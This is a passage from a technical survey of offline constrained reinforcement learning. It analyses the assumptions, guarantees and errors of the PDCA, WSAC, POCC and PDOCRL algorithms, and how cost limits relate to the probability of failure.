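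One variant of PDCA works without a Slater margin by setting B to 1/((1−γ)ε), but n then grows like 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes 16 times as much data. This variant also allows a comparison with any policy that meets the limits and whose ratio is in W. The main text omits the condition that the policy meets the limits, but the proof needs it. A second variant runs PDCA with a stricter limit, as DPDL does, and returns a policy with J_c(π̂) ≤ τ at the same 1/√n rate. For this, W must also contain the ratio of a policy that is optimal under a substantially stricter limit.

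### The cost of policies that the log does not cover

The multiplier player's choice depends on whether J_c(π_k) is above or below τ, which a comparison with another policy doesn't establish. PDCA therefore uses a separate off-policy evaluation oracle to estimate J_c(π_k) to within a small error in both directions. Mistakes near the limit add little to the multiplier player's regret, which is proportional to the distance between J_c(π_k) and τ.

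Hong and colleagues assume coverage of every candidate policy because of this oracle, since nobody knows in advance which policies the algorithm will visit. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) criticises such assumptions because a few bad policies can make the coefficient exponentially large, as in the combination lock. In safety problems, the assumption requires data on dangerous behaviour, which a careful operator will have tried to avoid.

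Even full coverage may not be enough, because the oracle's error must be of order C_2√(log(|F|/δ)/n)/(1−γ) whenever the log covers π_k and F contains its cost function. In the hidden-subset example, this would require accurate estimates from a fixed number of records regardless of the number of states, which is impossible. Hong and colleagues exclude that exact example by assuming that a single policy generated the log, but the layered version raises the same problem. The oracle they cite, a method by Zanette (2022), has an extra factor in its error that measures how far the class is from being complete, so using it brings back part of the completeness assumption. The alternative is to require W to contain the ratio of every π_k, in which case any function with a small err gives an accurate estimate. The practical version of PDCA trains its evaluator this way.

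Hong and colleagues suggest that pessimistic cost estimates might remove the need for full coverage. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, conjecture that primal-dual methods can't do without it. They cite a result by Cui and Du that coverage of a single policy is not enough to solve two-player zero-sum games offline. The analogy is weak because the opponent's moves in such a game affect the transitions, so the data must contain evidence about those moves, whereas a multiplier never acts in the environment.

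The conjecture is also too broad as stated, since PEDI and DPDL both adjust multipliers without needing full coverage.

A small change to PDCA shows that general function classes are not an obstacle either. In the changed version, the cost critic chooses the function with the largest starting cost g(s_0,π_k) among all those whose err is below the statistical tolerance. The true cost function is in this set, so the chosen value is at least J_c(π_k) even if the logged data don't cover π_k at all. The multiplier player then uses this value. The reward critic does the opposite, choosing the function with the smallest starting value.

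An identity in Hong and colleagues' appendix bounds the amount by which the estimated cost of π_k exceeds the true cost of π*. The bound consists of the policy player's regret term and an error that depends only on the ratio of π*. Adding the regrets of the two players gives

J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) + λ(J_c(π̂) − τ) ≤ e for every λ between 0 and B,

where e shrinks like 1/√n once K is large enough. Taking λ = 0 bounds the loss of reward, and taking λ = B bounds the violation in the same way as before. The average of the critics' starting costs is also an upper bound on J_c(π̂) that the user can compute, like the one in PEDI. The remaining difficulty is computational, since each critic now has to solve a min-max problem with a constraint. Linear-programming methods avoid evaluating each intermediate policy by a different route.

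### A fixed penalty relative to a reference policy

Wei and colleagues drop the multiplier player. Their algorithm, Weighted Safe Actor-Critic (WSAC), fixes λ in advance and compares every policy with a reference policy π_ref, which the user must be able to query in any state. The reference can be an existing controller or the policy that generated the log. If no record of the logging policy exists, the user can train a model to imitate it.

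The critics resemble PDCA's. One makes the current policy's reward look low and the other makes its cost look high, both relative to the logged actions. The policy player then runs a no-regret method on

f_r(s,a) − λ max(f_c(s,a) − f_c(s,π_ref), 0).

WSAC penalizes an action if its estimated cost is above the reference policy's, but doesn't reward it for being safer. Because λ is fixed, WSAC doesn't have to estimate the absolute cost of any policy, and the logged data has to cover only π_ref.

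Theorem 5.2 assumes that F and a similar class for costs contain the value functions of every candidate policy, at least approximately, and that W contains the ratio of π_ref. In the notation used here, it states that with probability at least 1−δ

J_r(π̂) ≥ J_r(π_ref) − e

J_c(π̂) ≤ J_c(π_ref) + e + 1/((1−γ)²λ)

where the statistical part of e shrinks like C_2/√n, and the rest comes from stopping after finitely many rounds and from errors in the function classes. A second theorem allows a wide range of weights on err when the logging policy is the reference. Wei and colleagues call this property safe robust policy improvement. It is useful because offline users can't tune such weights by trial and error.

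The last term of the cost bound is small only when λ is large. With γ = 0.95, the term equals 400/λ, so keeping it below 0.001 requires λ above 400,000. The range of the functions that the policy player receives grows with λ, and the number of rounds in the standard regret bound grows roughly with λ².

The algorithm must also solve a min-max problem for both critics in each round. Wei and colleagues call it computationally efficient because it has no inner loop for the multiplier and no evaluation oracle. It is more efficient than PDCA, but gradient methods are not generally guaranteed to solve the min-max problem when the critics are neural networks.

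The guarantee is also weaker than the word "improvement" implies, because returning π_ref, which the user can already access, satisfies both inequalities exactly. Wei and colleagues remark that choosing the optimal policy as the reference gives the optimal 1/√n rate with coverage of only one policy, but a user who could query the optimal policy in every state would not need to learn a policy.

### When the reference policy is unsafe

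Suppose that the drivers in the log took the short route on half of their trips. Their failure rate was then 0.026, which is 2.6 times the limit of 0.01, and their reward was 0.8. If their policy is the reference, Theorem 5.2 bounds the new policy's cost by 0.026 plus the error terms, so the bound stays above the limit even with unlimited data.

Wei and colleagues build the limit τ into the cost by subtracting a constant, which cancels whenever the critic compares two actions. The theoretical version of WSAC therefore returns the same policy for any τ, whether 0.01 or 0.001, as long as the class of cost functions allows for such a shift.

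This example also reveals an error in Theorem 5.2. If the critics equal the true failure rates and rewards, the short route scores 1 − λ(0.05 − 0.026) and the safe route scores 0.6 with no penalty. For any λ above 16.7, the policy player ends up always taking the safe route. The reward is then 0.6, which is 0.2 below the reference's, although according to the theorem the loss should disappear with enough data and rounds.

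The proof of Lemma 2 mistakenly treats the reference policy's penalty against itself as zero. The algorithm computes the penalty separately for each action, so a reference that randomises between a low-cost and a high-cost action incurs a penalty for the high-cost one. The step is valid only if all the actions the reference takes in a given state have the same estimated cost, as they do for a deterministic policy. The error affects the most natural choice of reference, the logging policy, which usually randomises because otherwise the log would contain only one action per state.

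The algorithm is easy to repair by making the penalty compare the current policy's average cost in each state with the reference's. The policy player can then use the score f_r(s,a) − λf_c(s,a) in states where the current policy has a higher average cost than the reference, and f_r(s,a) elsewhere. With this change, the lemma also holds for randomised references. In the two-route example, the repaired algorithm settles on taking the short route half the time for any λ above 8.3, which reproduces the unsafe reference.

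In a small experiment by Wei and colleagues, the logging policy mixed an optimal policy with a random one, and WSAC returned safe policies even when the logging policy was unsafe. This is encouraging, but it doesn't follow from their theorem. The unintended penalty on high-cost actions may partly explain the result, since in the two-route example it leads WSAC from an unsafe reference policy to the safe route.

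WSAC is more useful when the reference policy is known to be safe. If the reference is the logging policy, its safety is easy to check because the log directly records the policy's failures. Four failures in 1,000 independent trips give an exact 95% upper bound of about 0.009 on the policy's failure rate, just under the limit.

With a safe reference, however, WSAC can't use the rest of the permitted risk. If the reference always takes the safe route, its cost is 0.002, and for any λ above 8.3 WSAC also always takes the safe route and earns a reward of 0.6. The best policy within the limit earns 0.667. To use the remaining 0.008 of permitted cost, WSAC would need to estimate how far each policy's cost is from τ, which it was designed to avoid.

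## Linear-programming methods under partial coverage (2024–2026)

PDCA can use all of the permitted risk, unlike WSAC, but it needs data on every policy it tries. Three papers from 2024 to 2026 avoid this requirement by adapting the linear program over occupancy measures, which DPDL solves for finite problems, to large state spaces.

### Weights on the log instead of policies

These methods search over density ratios w(s,a) = d(s,a)/μ(s,a), where d is a candidate occupancy measure. The ratio weights each record, so the estimated cost per step is the average of w(s,a)c(s,a) over the log. An algorithm can compare that average with (1−γ)τ and adjust λ without a separate off-policy evaluation. Every candidate ratio comes from a class W of functions with a common upper bound, so the estimate is reasonably accurate even for the bad candidates that appear in early rounds.

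In the log of 1,000 trips with 50 on the short route, "always short" gives each short trip a weight of 20. The standard error of its estimated cost is 0.032, about three times the limit of 0.01. With the cap of 4 from the DPDL example, the standard error for the riskiest candidate is 0.006.

However, a set of weights w may not correspond to any policy. A learner that doesn't check for this could put all the weight on low-cost records and report a low cost. The flow equations rule this out, but there is one for every state, which is far too many to check when the states are camera images. The three methods differ mainly in how they enforce these equations and how they turn the weights into a policy.

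### Linear Markov decision processes

The algorithm that Hong and Tewari published in 2024 is for linear Markov decision processes, where

P(s'|s,a) = Σ_j x_j(s,a) ψ_j(s')

with p known features x_j and unknown functions ψ_j. If the features are nonnegative and add up to 1, each action draws the next state from one of p unknown distributions, with known mixing probabilities. In PEDI's linear kernel processes, by contrast, the known features also depend on s'. Rewards and costs are linear in the features x_j too.

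Under this structure, the one-step backup of any function is linear in the features, so the class of linear functions is Bellman complete and contains every policy's value function without further assumptions. The linear program is also smaller, because an occupancy measure d affects the rewards, the costs and the flow into each state only through its average feature vector Σ d(s,a)x(s,a), which has p entries regardless of the number of states.

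An earlier algorithm by Gabbianelli and colleagues, for the same processes without constraints, needed n to grow like 1/ε⁴ because it used nested loops and fresh records at every step. Hong and Tewari restrict the average feature vector to a set on which the log gives accurate estimates for all candidates at once. This removes the inner loop, and n grows like 1/ε². The log has to cover only an optimal policy, but the user must know an upper bound on that policy's coefficient C*. They also extend the algorithm to cost limits. However, the features must make the transitions exactly linear, and few people could write down such features for a car or a patient.

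### Convex objectives and an auxiliary class

*Safe and Efficient* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents POCC, a method that handles convex functions of the occupancy measure as objectives and constraints, not just linear ones. For example, it can minimise the distance from an expert's behaviour while limiting the time spent in unsafe states. POCC minimises the objective over w in W, allowing the estimated cost to exceed the limit by at most a small κ and the absolute errors in the flow equations, summed over all states, to be at most ζ. Both κ and ζ shrink like 1/√n.

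If the absolute errors sum to ζ and we turn w into a policy, the policy's true occupancy measure differs from the intended one by at most ζ/(1−γ) in total, and its cost per step differs from the intended cost by at most the same amount. To estimate this sum from limited data, Zhang and colleagues assume a second class X that contains, for every w in W, the function x_w that is +1 in states where w puts too much weight and −1 where it puts too little. Multiplying the errors by x_w and adding them up gives the sum of their absolute values.

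X seems hard for a user to choose because it has to encode the direction of the flow error in every state, for every candidate. Including all sign patterns is safe, but the required n then grows in proportion to the number of states, as it does for PDCA when W has to allow for every hidden subset.

There is also a gap between the assumption and the algorithm. The class X covers the signs of the true errors, while POCC limits the sum of absolute errors computed from the log. Suppose γ = 0 and an episode is equally likely to start in any of a million states. A log of 1,000 records gives weight to at most 1,000 of them, so the computed errors add up to about 2 even for the correct ratio, as they would for a completely wrong one. Limiting the largest x-weighted error over X, instead of the sum of absolute errors, would repair this. (The printed condition also contains the true transition probabilities,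 which a program would have to replace with logged next states.)

With these repairs, and with a cap C on the functions in W, the guarantee for an ordinary cost is that with high probability

J_c(π̂) ≤ τ + O( C √(log(|W||X|/δ)) / ((1−γ)²√n) )

after enough rounds, with a similar bound on the loss of reward. The Slater margin affects only the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues claim to improve on DPDL and PDCA by a factor of 1/(1−γ), but they measure cost per step and compare it with bounds on cumulative cost. On the cumulative scale the three bounds depend on γ in the same way.

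### Extracting a policy from density ratios

At the end, POCC has a ratio w and needs a policy. The formula is

π(a|s) = w(s,a) μ(a|s) / Σ_b w(s,b) μ(b|s)

where μ(a|s) is the probability that the logging policy takes action a in state s. When all the weights in a state are zero, the formula gives every action equal probability. Users rarely know μ(a|s). Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating it by counting how often the log contains each action in each state, and in their main experiments this worked well. One of them was on FrozenLake, which has only 64 squares.

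Counting can fail with constant probability however large the log is, and the two-route example has a mild form of this problem. The correct ratios are 3.33 for the short route and 0.877 for the safe one. If the log contains 60 short trips instead of 50, counting gives a policy that takes the short route 19.5% of the time, for a cost of 0.0114. Any count of short trips above 50 leads to a violation, which happens in about 46% of logs. A larger log makes the violations smaller, but they still occur in nearly half of logs, whatever the size.

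The violation can also be large when there are many states. Suppose the vehicle starts from one of a million addresses and faces the same two routes at each. A log of 1,000 trips has no records for at least 99.9% of the addresses. At those addresses the policy has no counts to use, so it chooses each route with equal probability, and the cost is 0.026, or 2.6 times the limit. This happens even though w is exactly right everywhere.

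One remedy is to train a model to imitate the logging policy, but this requires another function class that contains that policy. Imitation is unnecessary if the operator recorded the probability of each action when the data were collected. In the first version of *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (May 2025), Hong and Tewari look for a method that needs neither the extra function class nor the recorded probabilities.

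### Two copies of the occupancy measure

Ko joined them for a revised version in 2026. Their algorithm, PDOCRL, starts by writing the occupancy measure twice. The copy d collects the rewards and costs, and the copy ν describes how the policy acts. The linear program then has the cost limit and two sets of equations:

Σ_a ν(s,a) = (1−γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ d(s',a') P(s|s',a') for every state

ν(s,a) = d(s,a) for every state-action pair.

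As before, ρ is the distribution of starting states. The Lagrangian has a multiplier V(s) for each flow equation, Q(s,a) for each equation linking the copies, and λ for the cost constraint.

Splitting a variable into two equal copies seems to achieve nothing, but it lets us choose a convenient form for ν. Call the right-hand side of the flow equation F(s). If we set ν(s,a) = π(a|s)F(s) for some policy π, every flow equation holds automatically, whatever d is, and the terms with V vanish. The policy is now a variable in its own right. What remains of the Lagrangian, with d = wμ, is

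L(w, π; Q, λ) = (1−γ)( E[Q(s_0,π)] + λτ ) + E_μ[ w(s,a)( r − λc + γQ(s',π) − Q(s,a) ) ]

where Q(s,π) is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions of π. We can estimate the second expectation by averaging over the log, and no term requires knowledge of μ. In their 2024 paper, Hong and Tewari had already used this substitution for linear processes, following Gabbianelli and colleagues.

Let Q^π_λ be the value function of π for the combined reward r − λc. Two facts about L do most of the work in the proofs:

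- If Q = Q^π_λ, then L = (1−γ)( J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − τ) ) for every w. The bracket after w averages to zero over next states, so the weights make no difference.
- If w is the true density ratio of π, L has the same value for every Q, because the two copies agree and Q multiplies zero.

In both cases L is the ordinary Lagrangian of the constrained problem, scaled by 1−γ. The function Q therefore tests whether the weights w correspond to the policy π.

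### Saddle points with the wrong policy

If W and the class for Q contained every function, any saddle point of L would give an optimal policy, provided the upper bound on λ is large enough. Hong and Tewari prove in Proposition 4 of the 2025 version that a saddle point may not give an optimal policy when the classes are restricted, even if they contain the optimal ratio and the optimal value function.

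We can see it on the two routes. At the optimal multiplier, 8.3, the combined reward r − λc is 0.583 for both routes. Suppose this is the only function in the class for Q. Then

L = 0.583 + λτ + (8.3 − λ) · (average of w·c)

and the policy has dropped out. With the correct w the average is 0.01, equal to τ, so L is 0.667 for every λ and every policy. At λ = 8.3 changing w makes no difference either. The correct weights and "always short" are therefore part of a saddle point, although "always short" violates the limit by 0.04. The weights describe a safe policy that the vehicle doesn't follow, and the only available Q can't detect the mismatch.

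If the function r − 30c is added to the class, choosing it together with λ = 30 against "always short" lowers L to 1 − 1.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, so "always short" is no longer part of a saddle point. Against the correct mixture, the same choice leaves L at 0.667.

Here the missing functions belonged to other multipliers, but in problems with several steps, the value functions of other policies matter too. Suppose there is no cost limit, and the vehicle drives to a junction before it chooses a route. Suppose also that the only Q is the optimal value function and that W includes a ratio that is zero everywhere. With that ratio, L equals (1−γ)E[Q(s_0,π)], which depends on what the vehicle does at the start but not at the junction. A saddle point can therefore contain any choice of route. Adding the value function of the "always safe" policy would show that this policy earns less.

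Hong and Tewari therefore assume that the class for Q contains the value function of every policy. The proof that this is enough is short. Suppose (ŵ, π̂; Q̂, λ̂) is a saddle point. Replacing (ŵ, π̂) by the optimal pair (w*, π*) can't increase L, and the new value is at least (1−γ)J_r(π*) because π* meets the limit. Replacing (Q̂, λ̂) by (Q^π̂_λ, λ) can't decrease L. Combining the two gives

J_r(π*) ≤ J_r(π̂) − λ( J_c(π̂) − τ )

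for every λ between 0 and its ceiling B. With λ = 0, the policy π̂ earns at least as much as π*. With λ = B, any violation would have to earn at least B per unit in extra reward, which is impossible when B is above λ*.

For one alternative, Hong and Tewari cite a 2022 algorithm by Zhan and colleagues that penalises weights far from 1. The penalty singles out one saddle point but also distorts the objective, so n must grow like 1/ε⁴. The assumption about value functions does not change the rate. It is weaker than Bellman completeness under every policy, because repeated backups converge to a policy's value function, so a complete class must contain that function, at least in the limit. It is still much stronger than assuming only that the class contains the optimal policy's value function.

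### One round of PDOCRL

PDOCRL searches for the saddle point iteratively. In each round, it chooses the Q_k that minimizes the estimated L for the current w_k and π_k. With a cost limit, the best response in λ is B if the weighted average cost exceeds (1−γ)τ, and 0 otherwise. The policy update is the exponential one from PDCA, which favours actions with a high Q_k and requires no explicit policy class. PDOCRL updates the weights with a no-regret method, such as a gradient step followed by a projection back onto W.

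Hong and Tewari call the algorithm oracle-efficient, meaning it is fast if given a routine that solves each of these optimisation problems over W and over the class for Q. No such routine has a general guarantee for neural networks. The problems are still simpler than PDCA's, whose critics require a maximisation inside a minimisation.

To see why the log needs to cover only π*, compare L at (w*, π*; Q_k, λ_k) with L at (w_k, π_k; Q^{π_k}_λ, λ). The difference splits into three parts:

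- The part from the policy is Σ_s d*(s)[ Q_k(s,π*) − Q_k(s,π_k) ], where d* is the optimal policy's share of time in each state. The exponential updates make its average small in every state separately, so it adds no sampling error.
- The part from the weights compares w* with w_k. The no-regret method keeps it small as long as W contains w*.
- The part from Q and λ is at most the sampling error, because Q_k and λ_k already minimise the estimate, and the class contains Q^{π_k}_λ.

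PDOCRL doesn't use the true density ratio of π_k. If π_k visits states that are missing from the log, w_k can't put weight on them. In the combination lock, suppose state 21 has a cost and the log stops at state 17. Then the estimated L includes the predicted cost of moving on from state 17, and no later record offsets it. Minimising over Q selects the highest available prediction of that cost, and the true one is among the options. PDOCRL is therefore pessimistic without an explicit margin.

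### The guarantee and the Slater margin

Averaging over the rounds bounds the cost and reward of the mixture policy π̂. The guarantee assumes independent records, a known bound C* on the coverage of an optimal policy, w* in W, the value functions of all policies in the class for Q, and a Slater margin. In cumulative terms, it gives with probability at least 1−δ

J_c(π̂) ≤ τ + ε for every cost, and J_r(π̂) ≥ J_r(π*) − ε

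with ε of the order of C*/((1−γ)²√n), up to logarithms of δ and the sizes of the classes. This rate leaves out the Slater margin. Theorem 17, in the appendix of the 2026 version, has

ε of the order of C*/(1−γ) · ( 1/φ̄ + 1/(1−γ) ) / √n

where φ̄ is the margin per step. The first term in the brackets comes from the multipliers, which can be as large as about 1/φ̄, and the second from the size of Q.

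For rare events, the hidden term 1/φ̄ is larger than 1/(1−γ). A margin can't exceed the limit, so if τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, then φ̄ ≤ 0.0005 and 1/φ̄ is at least 2,000, while 1/(1−γ) is 20. The required n is then at least 10,000 times what the simpler rate gives. It could be larger still, because the sum of the two terms applies to a class whose functions stay within about 1/(1−γ), but the value function of r − λc can be as large as (1+λ)/(1−γ). For a class large enough to contain all of these value functions, the product 1/(φ̄(1−γ)) would replace the sum.

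The cost bound can be much tighter than the reward bound. As with PDCA, if the loss of reward is at most e, the violation is at most e/(B−λ*). Since λ* is at most 1/φ̄, a ceiling of B = 2/φ̄ makes the violation at most φ̄e, and the factor φ̄ cancels the 1/φ̄ in e. A small margin therefore weakens the reward bound, or greatly increases the data needed to maintain it, but doesn't weaken the cost bound in the same way.

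The first fact about L also gives the user a number for a particular policy. For any policy π and any w in W,

(1−γ)J_c(π) ≤ max_Q { (1−γ)E[Q(s_0,π)] + average of w·( c + γQ(s',π) − Q ) } + sampling error

provided that the class contains the cost function of π. The user can try different ratios and keep the lowest bound. If the log doesn't cover π, every choice of w may give a loose bound, but the bounds are still valid.

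### Comparing the assumptions

The table restates, for cumulative cost, Hong and Tewari's comparison of PDOCRL with three earlier algorithms. C is the relevant coverage coefficient, and the sample sizes omit logarithmic factors and the dependence on the Slater margin.

| Method | Coverage | Oracle-efficient | Needs μ | Function classes must contain | Required n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | full | yes | no | the backup of every function under every policy | C²/((1−γ)¹⁰ε²) |
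| PDCA | full | no | no | value function and ratio of every policy | C²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) |
| POCC | partial | yes | yes | optimal ratio, and x_w for every w | C²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) |
| PDOCRL | partial | yes | no | value function of every policy, and optimal ratio | C²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) |
| Lower bound | – | – | – | – | C/((1−γ)³ε²) |

The entry for PDCA slightly overstates its requirements, since PDCA needs the ratios of all policies only if they replace its evaluation oracle. PDOCRL's sample size exceeds the lower bound by a factor of C/(1−γ), which is 400 for C = 20 and γ = 0.95. The lower bound is for problems without constraints, so we can't tell from it whether the dependence on the margin is necessary.

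The logging policy is the easiest of these assumptions for a user to check, because an operator can record action probabilities from the start. A user can also check for a Slater margin if the log contains plenty of data from a clearly safe policy. For example, the exact upper bound of 0.0031 on the safe route's failure rate certifies a margin of at least 0.0069, while the true margin is 0.008.

Coverage of the optimal policy is harder to check because C* depends on that policy, which is unknown. The user can raise the cap on w and see whether the estimated reward improves, as DPDL does with its own cap, but each increase makes the estimates noisier. It is also uncertain whether W contains w*, because w* depends on the same unknown policy.

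Data can at least refute the assumption that a process is linear. Under that assumption, the average of any function of the next state, such as whether a patient is in intensive care, must be linear in the features of the current state and action. An ordinary regression can test this for one function at a time, but passing the test for some functions doesn't prove that it holds for the rest.

The hardest assumption to check is that the function class contains the value functions of all policies. It holds automatically for a full table of states and actions, and for linear processes with the right features. For a neural network, the user can take one policy and look for a function in the class that passes every weighted test on new records. If none passes, the assumption is false. A function that passes may still be the wrong one, as in the hidden-subset example of Foster and colleagues, and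 the user would still have to check every other policy. The computable bound on J_c(π) requires only that the class contain the cost value function of the policy being evaluated, but the user can't confirm that from the log either.

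## From expected cost to the probability of a catastrophe

The guarantees described so far bound an average cost, but a user who is worried about crashes wants to know how likely a crash is. In the FrozenLake experiment of Le and colleagues, the two are the same number. A fall into a hole costs 1 and ends the episode, so the total cost N of an episode is either 0 or 1, and without discounting

J_c(π) = E[N] = 0 · Pr(N = 0) + 1 · Pr(N = 1) = Pr(fall).

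The limit of 0.1 allows a fall in one episode in ten. A proof that J_c(π̂) ≤ τ + ε also proves that the probability of a fall is at most τ + ε.

This use of an indicator cost predates offline constrained learning. Geibel, in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, defined the risk of a policy as the probability of entering a fatal state, and discounted the reward but not this risk. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, then showed that the risk is an expected cumulative cost, which makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process.

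The equality requires that the event happen at most once per episode and that its cost not be discounted. Le and colleagues mention neither condition when they present limits on a probability as a special case of their problem. They equate the expected value of an indicator with the probability that a state is an error state. That is correct for a single state, but J_c adds up costs over a whole episode. Their theorems also require γ < 1, and the error term in their cost bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1. PEDI meets the second condition because it plans over H steps without discounting.

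Even under an exact limit on the probability of failure, an optimal policy usually fails as often as the limit allows. On the two delivery routes, the best policy fails with a probability of exactly 0.01. A policy can sometimes even do better by causing a failure. If every step has a small penalty, an accident that ends the episode avoids the remaining penalties. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) reports this behaviour in simulated controllers that minimise a running cost under a limit on the probability of a violation. In the simplest environment, the average cost was 16.38 for safe trajectories, 0.96 for unsafe ones and 9.84 overall, so about 42% of the trajectories must have been unsafe. When the objective counted only the performance of safe trajectories, the average cost of unsafe ones rose to 6.85, but about 39% of trajectories were still unsafe. The change therefore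 did more to remove the incentive to fail than to make failures rarer.

### Events that can happen more than once

Suppose that a vehicle can drift out of its lane and return, and that each step outside the lane has a cost of 1. N is now the number of unsafe steps. Since N is at least 1 whenever the vehicle leaves the lane at all, Markov's inequality gives

Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] = J_c(π).

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes earlier work that uses this inequality to replace a limit on the probability, which is hard to enforce directly, with a limit on the expected count. Any policy that meets the second limit also meets the first. The argument fails if costs can be negative. If each safe step had a cost of −0.01, 100 safe steps would cancel the cost of one collision.

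The bound can be loose, because E[N] equals Pr(N ≥ 1) multiplied by the average number of unsafe steps in the episodes that have any. If the vehicle leaves its lane in 1% of episodes and stays out for ten steps each time, J_c is 0.1, ten times the true probability. A learner with a limit of 0.01 would reject this policy, even if the user accepts a 1% chance of leaving the lane. The occupancy measure doesn't distinguish one episode with ten unsafe steps from ten episodes with one unsafe step each, since both contribute the same share of time. Any method that uses only this measure therefore has to work with the expected number of unsafe steps.

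*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) shows how strict the replacement can be. For episodes of T+1 steps, it proves that if a policy exists whose probability of at least one violation in an episode is at most τ/(T+1), then some policy meets the limit on the count. With τ = 0.01 and 100 steps, this bound allows violations in at most one episode in 10,000.

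The strictness can also reduce the reward, and *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) bounds the loss. A policy that violates the constraint in a share τ of episodes has at most T+1 unsafe steps in each of them, so its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most (T+1)τ. Raising the limit on this number from τ to (T+1)τ can add at most λ*Tτ to the best achievable reward, where λ* is the optimal multiplier for the stricter limit. The best policy under the probability limit therefore gets at most λ*Tτ more reward than the best one under the stricter limit. With 100 steps and τ = 0.01, this is 0.99λ*, almost the Lagrangian penalty for one unsafe step in every episode.

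If the user can add a flag to the state that records whether the event has already happened, only the first unsafe step needs to have a cost. Without discounting, J_c is then exactly the probability of the event again. The user can reconstruct the flag from a log of complete episodes, but not from isolated transitions. However, unsafe steps after the first add no cost, so once a vehicle has left its lane, the constraint gives the policy no reason to bring it back. A second limit, on the expected number of unsafe steps, would discourage staying out of the lane.

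Online learners can instead constrain the probability of a violation directly, as in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026). The method runs the current policy for many episodes, records which ones stay safe throughout, and uses these outcomes to estimate how changing the policy would affect that probability. Doing the same from a fixed log requires reweighting whole episodes, and few long episodes in a log match the new policy.

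A limit above 1 does not bound the probability of at least one event. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares offline methods under a cumulative-cost limit of 5, and a policy with one unsafe step in every episode would reach only a fifth of that limit. Markov's inequality still implies that a policy that meets the limit can have 50 or more unsafe steps in at most 10% of episodes.

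### Discounting and late accidents

Now suppose the event ends the episode, but the algorithm discounts costs. Let T be the step at which the event happens, counting the first step as 0, with T infinite if it never happens. Then J_c(π) = E[γ^T]. An event at or before step H contributes at least γ^H, so

Pr(T ≤ H) ≤ γ^(−H) J_c(π).

Paternain and colleagues prove the equivalent result for repeatable events. Limiting the discounted count to γ^H τ keeps the probability of any violation up to step H below τ, but provides no guarantee for later steps.

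The table uses γ = 0.99. The last column assumes that J_c = 0.01 and that a vehicle has the same chance of crashing at every step until it crashes.

| Last step H | Factor γ^(−H) | J_c that guarantees a risk of at most 1% | Actual risk at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.0090 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.0037 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 20 | 0.00049 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 0.00000043 | 9.6% |

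The factor is for the worst case, in which all accidents happen at step H. For example, a policy that is certain to crash at step 500 has a J_c of 0.0066 and so meets a limit of 0.01. Training can also push a learner toward such policies, because delaying an accident reduces its discounted cost even if it doesn't make the accident less likely.

With a steady rate, the risk over 100 steps is almost equal to J_c. This is because, as Paternain and colleagues remark, discounting by γ has the same effect as stopping each episode at random, with probability 1−γ after every step. J_c is therefore the exact probability of a crash before the random stop, and with γ = 0.99 these episodes last 100 steps on average. (The printed remark has an extra factor of 1−γ, because it uses the probability of stopping at step t where the argument needs the probability of reaching step t.) A user can always read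 J_c as a probability in this way, but it applies to episodes of random length, and a real trip may last much longer.

For short episodes the correction is small. Discounting removes at most a share 1−γ^H of the cost of an event at or before step H. This share is roughly H(1−γ), or 10% for H = 10 and γ = 0.99. In FrozenLake, an agent can cross the 8×8 grid from corner to corner in 14 moves, and with the same γ a fall on the 14th move would count as 0.88. For long episodes, the user can raise γ. With γ = 0.999 the correction factor for 1,000 steps is only 2.7, but the data requirements of PDCA and PDOCRL, which grow like 1/(1−γ)⁴, become 10,000 times as large as with γ = 0.99.

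It also matters whether a theorem bounds J_c or the cost per step, (1−γ)J_c, which several of the papers use. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the cost per step is an error of 1 in J_c. For an event that can happen only once, J_c is between 0 and 1, so an error of 1 spans the whole range from "never" to "always at the first step". Estimating J_c to within 0.001 requires an error per step of at most 0.00001.

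These differences disappear when the limit is exactly zero, as in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If costs are never negative, J_c is zero only when the probability of a violation is zero, whatever the discount factor. However, a finite log typically gives J_c ≤ ε rather than J_c = 0, and the factor γ^(−H) then multiplies ε. A limit of zero also leaves no Slater margin, so DPDL's method of solving for a stricter limit cannot be used.

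### When one component of a mixture always fails

PEDI, PDCA, PDOCRL and the algorithm by Le and colleagues all return mixture policies, and their guarantees cover the average over the components. Suppose a mixture has 100 equally likely components, of which 99 never fail and one always does. Its J_c is 0.01, so it meets a limit of 0.01.

The chance of a failure over 100 trips depends on how often the vehicle draws a component from the mixture. If it draws a new component before every trip, each trip fails independently with probability 0.01, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If it draws one component at the start and keeps it, there is a 1% chance that all 100 trips fail and a 99% chance that none do. The expected number of failures is 1 in both cases. In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each draw once, about ten would crash on every trip.

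For any mixture, keeping the first draw for every trip never makes at least one failure more likely than drawing again before each trip. If p_k is the failure probability of component k, p̄ is the average and M is the number of trips, then the average of (1−p_k)^M over the components is at least (1−p̄)^M. But a vehicle that keeps a bad component no longer has the per-trip guarantee. By Markov's inequality, components with a failure probability above 0.1 can make up at most a tenth of a mixture that meets a limit of 0.01, but we can't tell from the guarantee which components these are.

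An operator can reduce the damage by recording which component was used on each trip and withdrawing any that fails. In the example, this works under either scheme because the bad component fails the first time it runs. A component that fails on 5% of trips would take longer to find. PEDI's certificate bounds the cost of each component separately, so the user can remove components whose bounds exceed the limit before any trip takes place, though this may also remove the ones that earn the extra reward.

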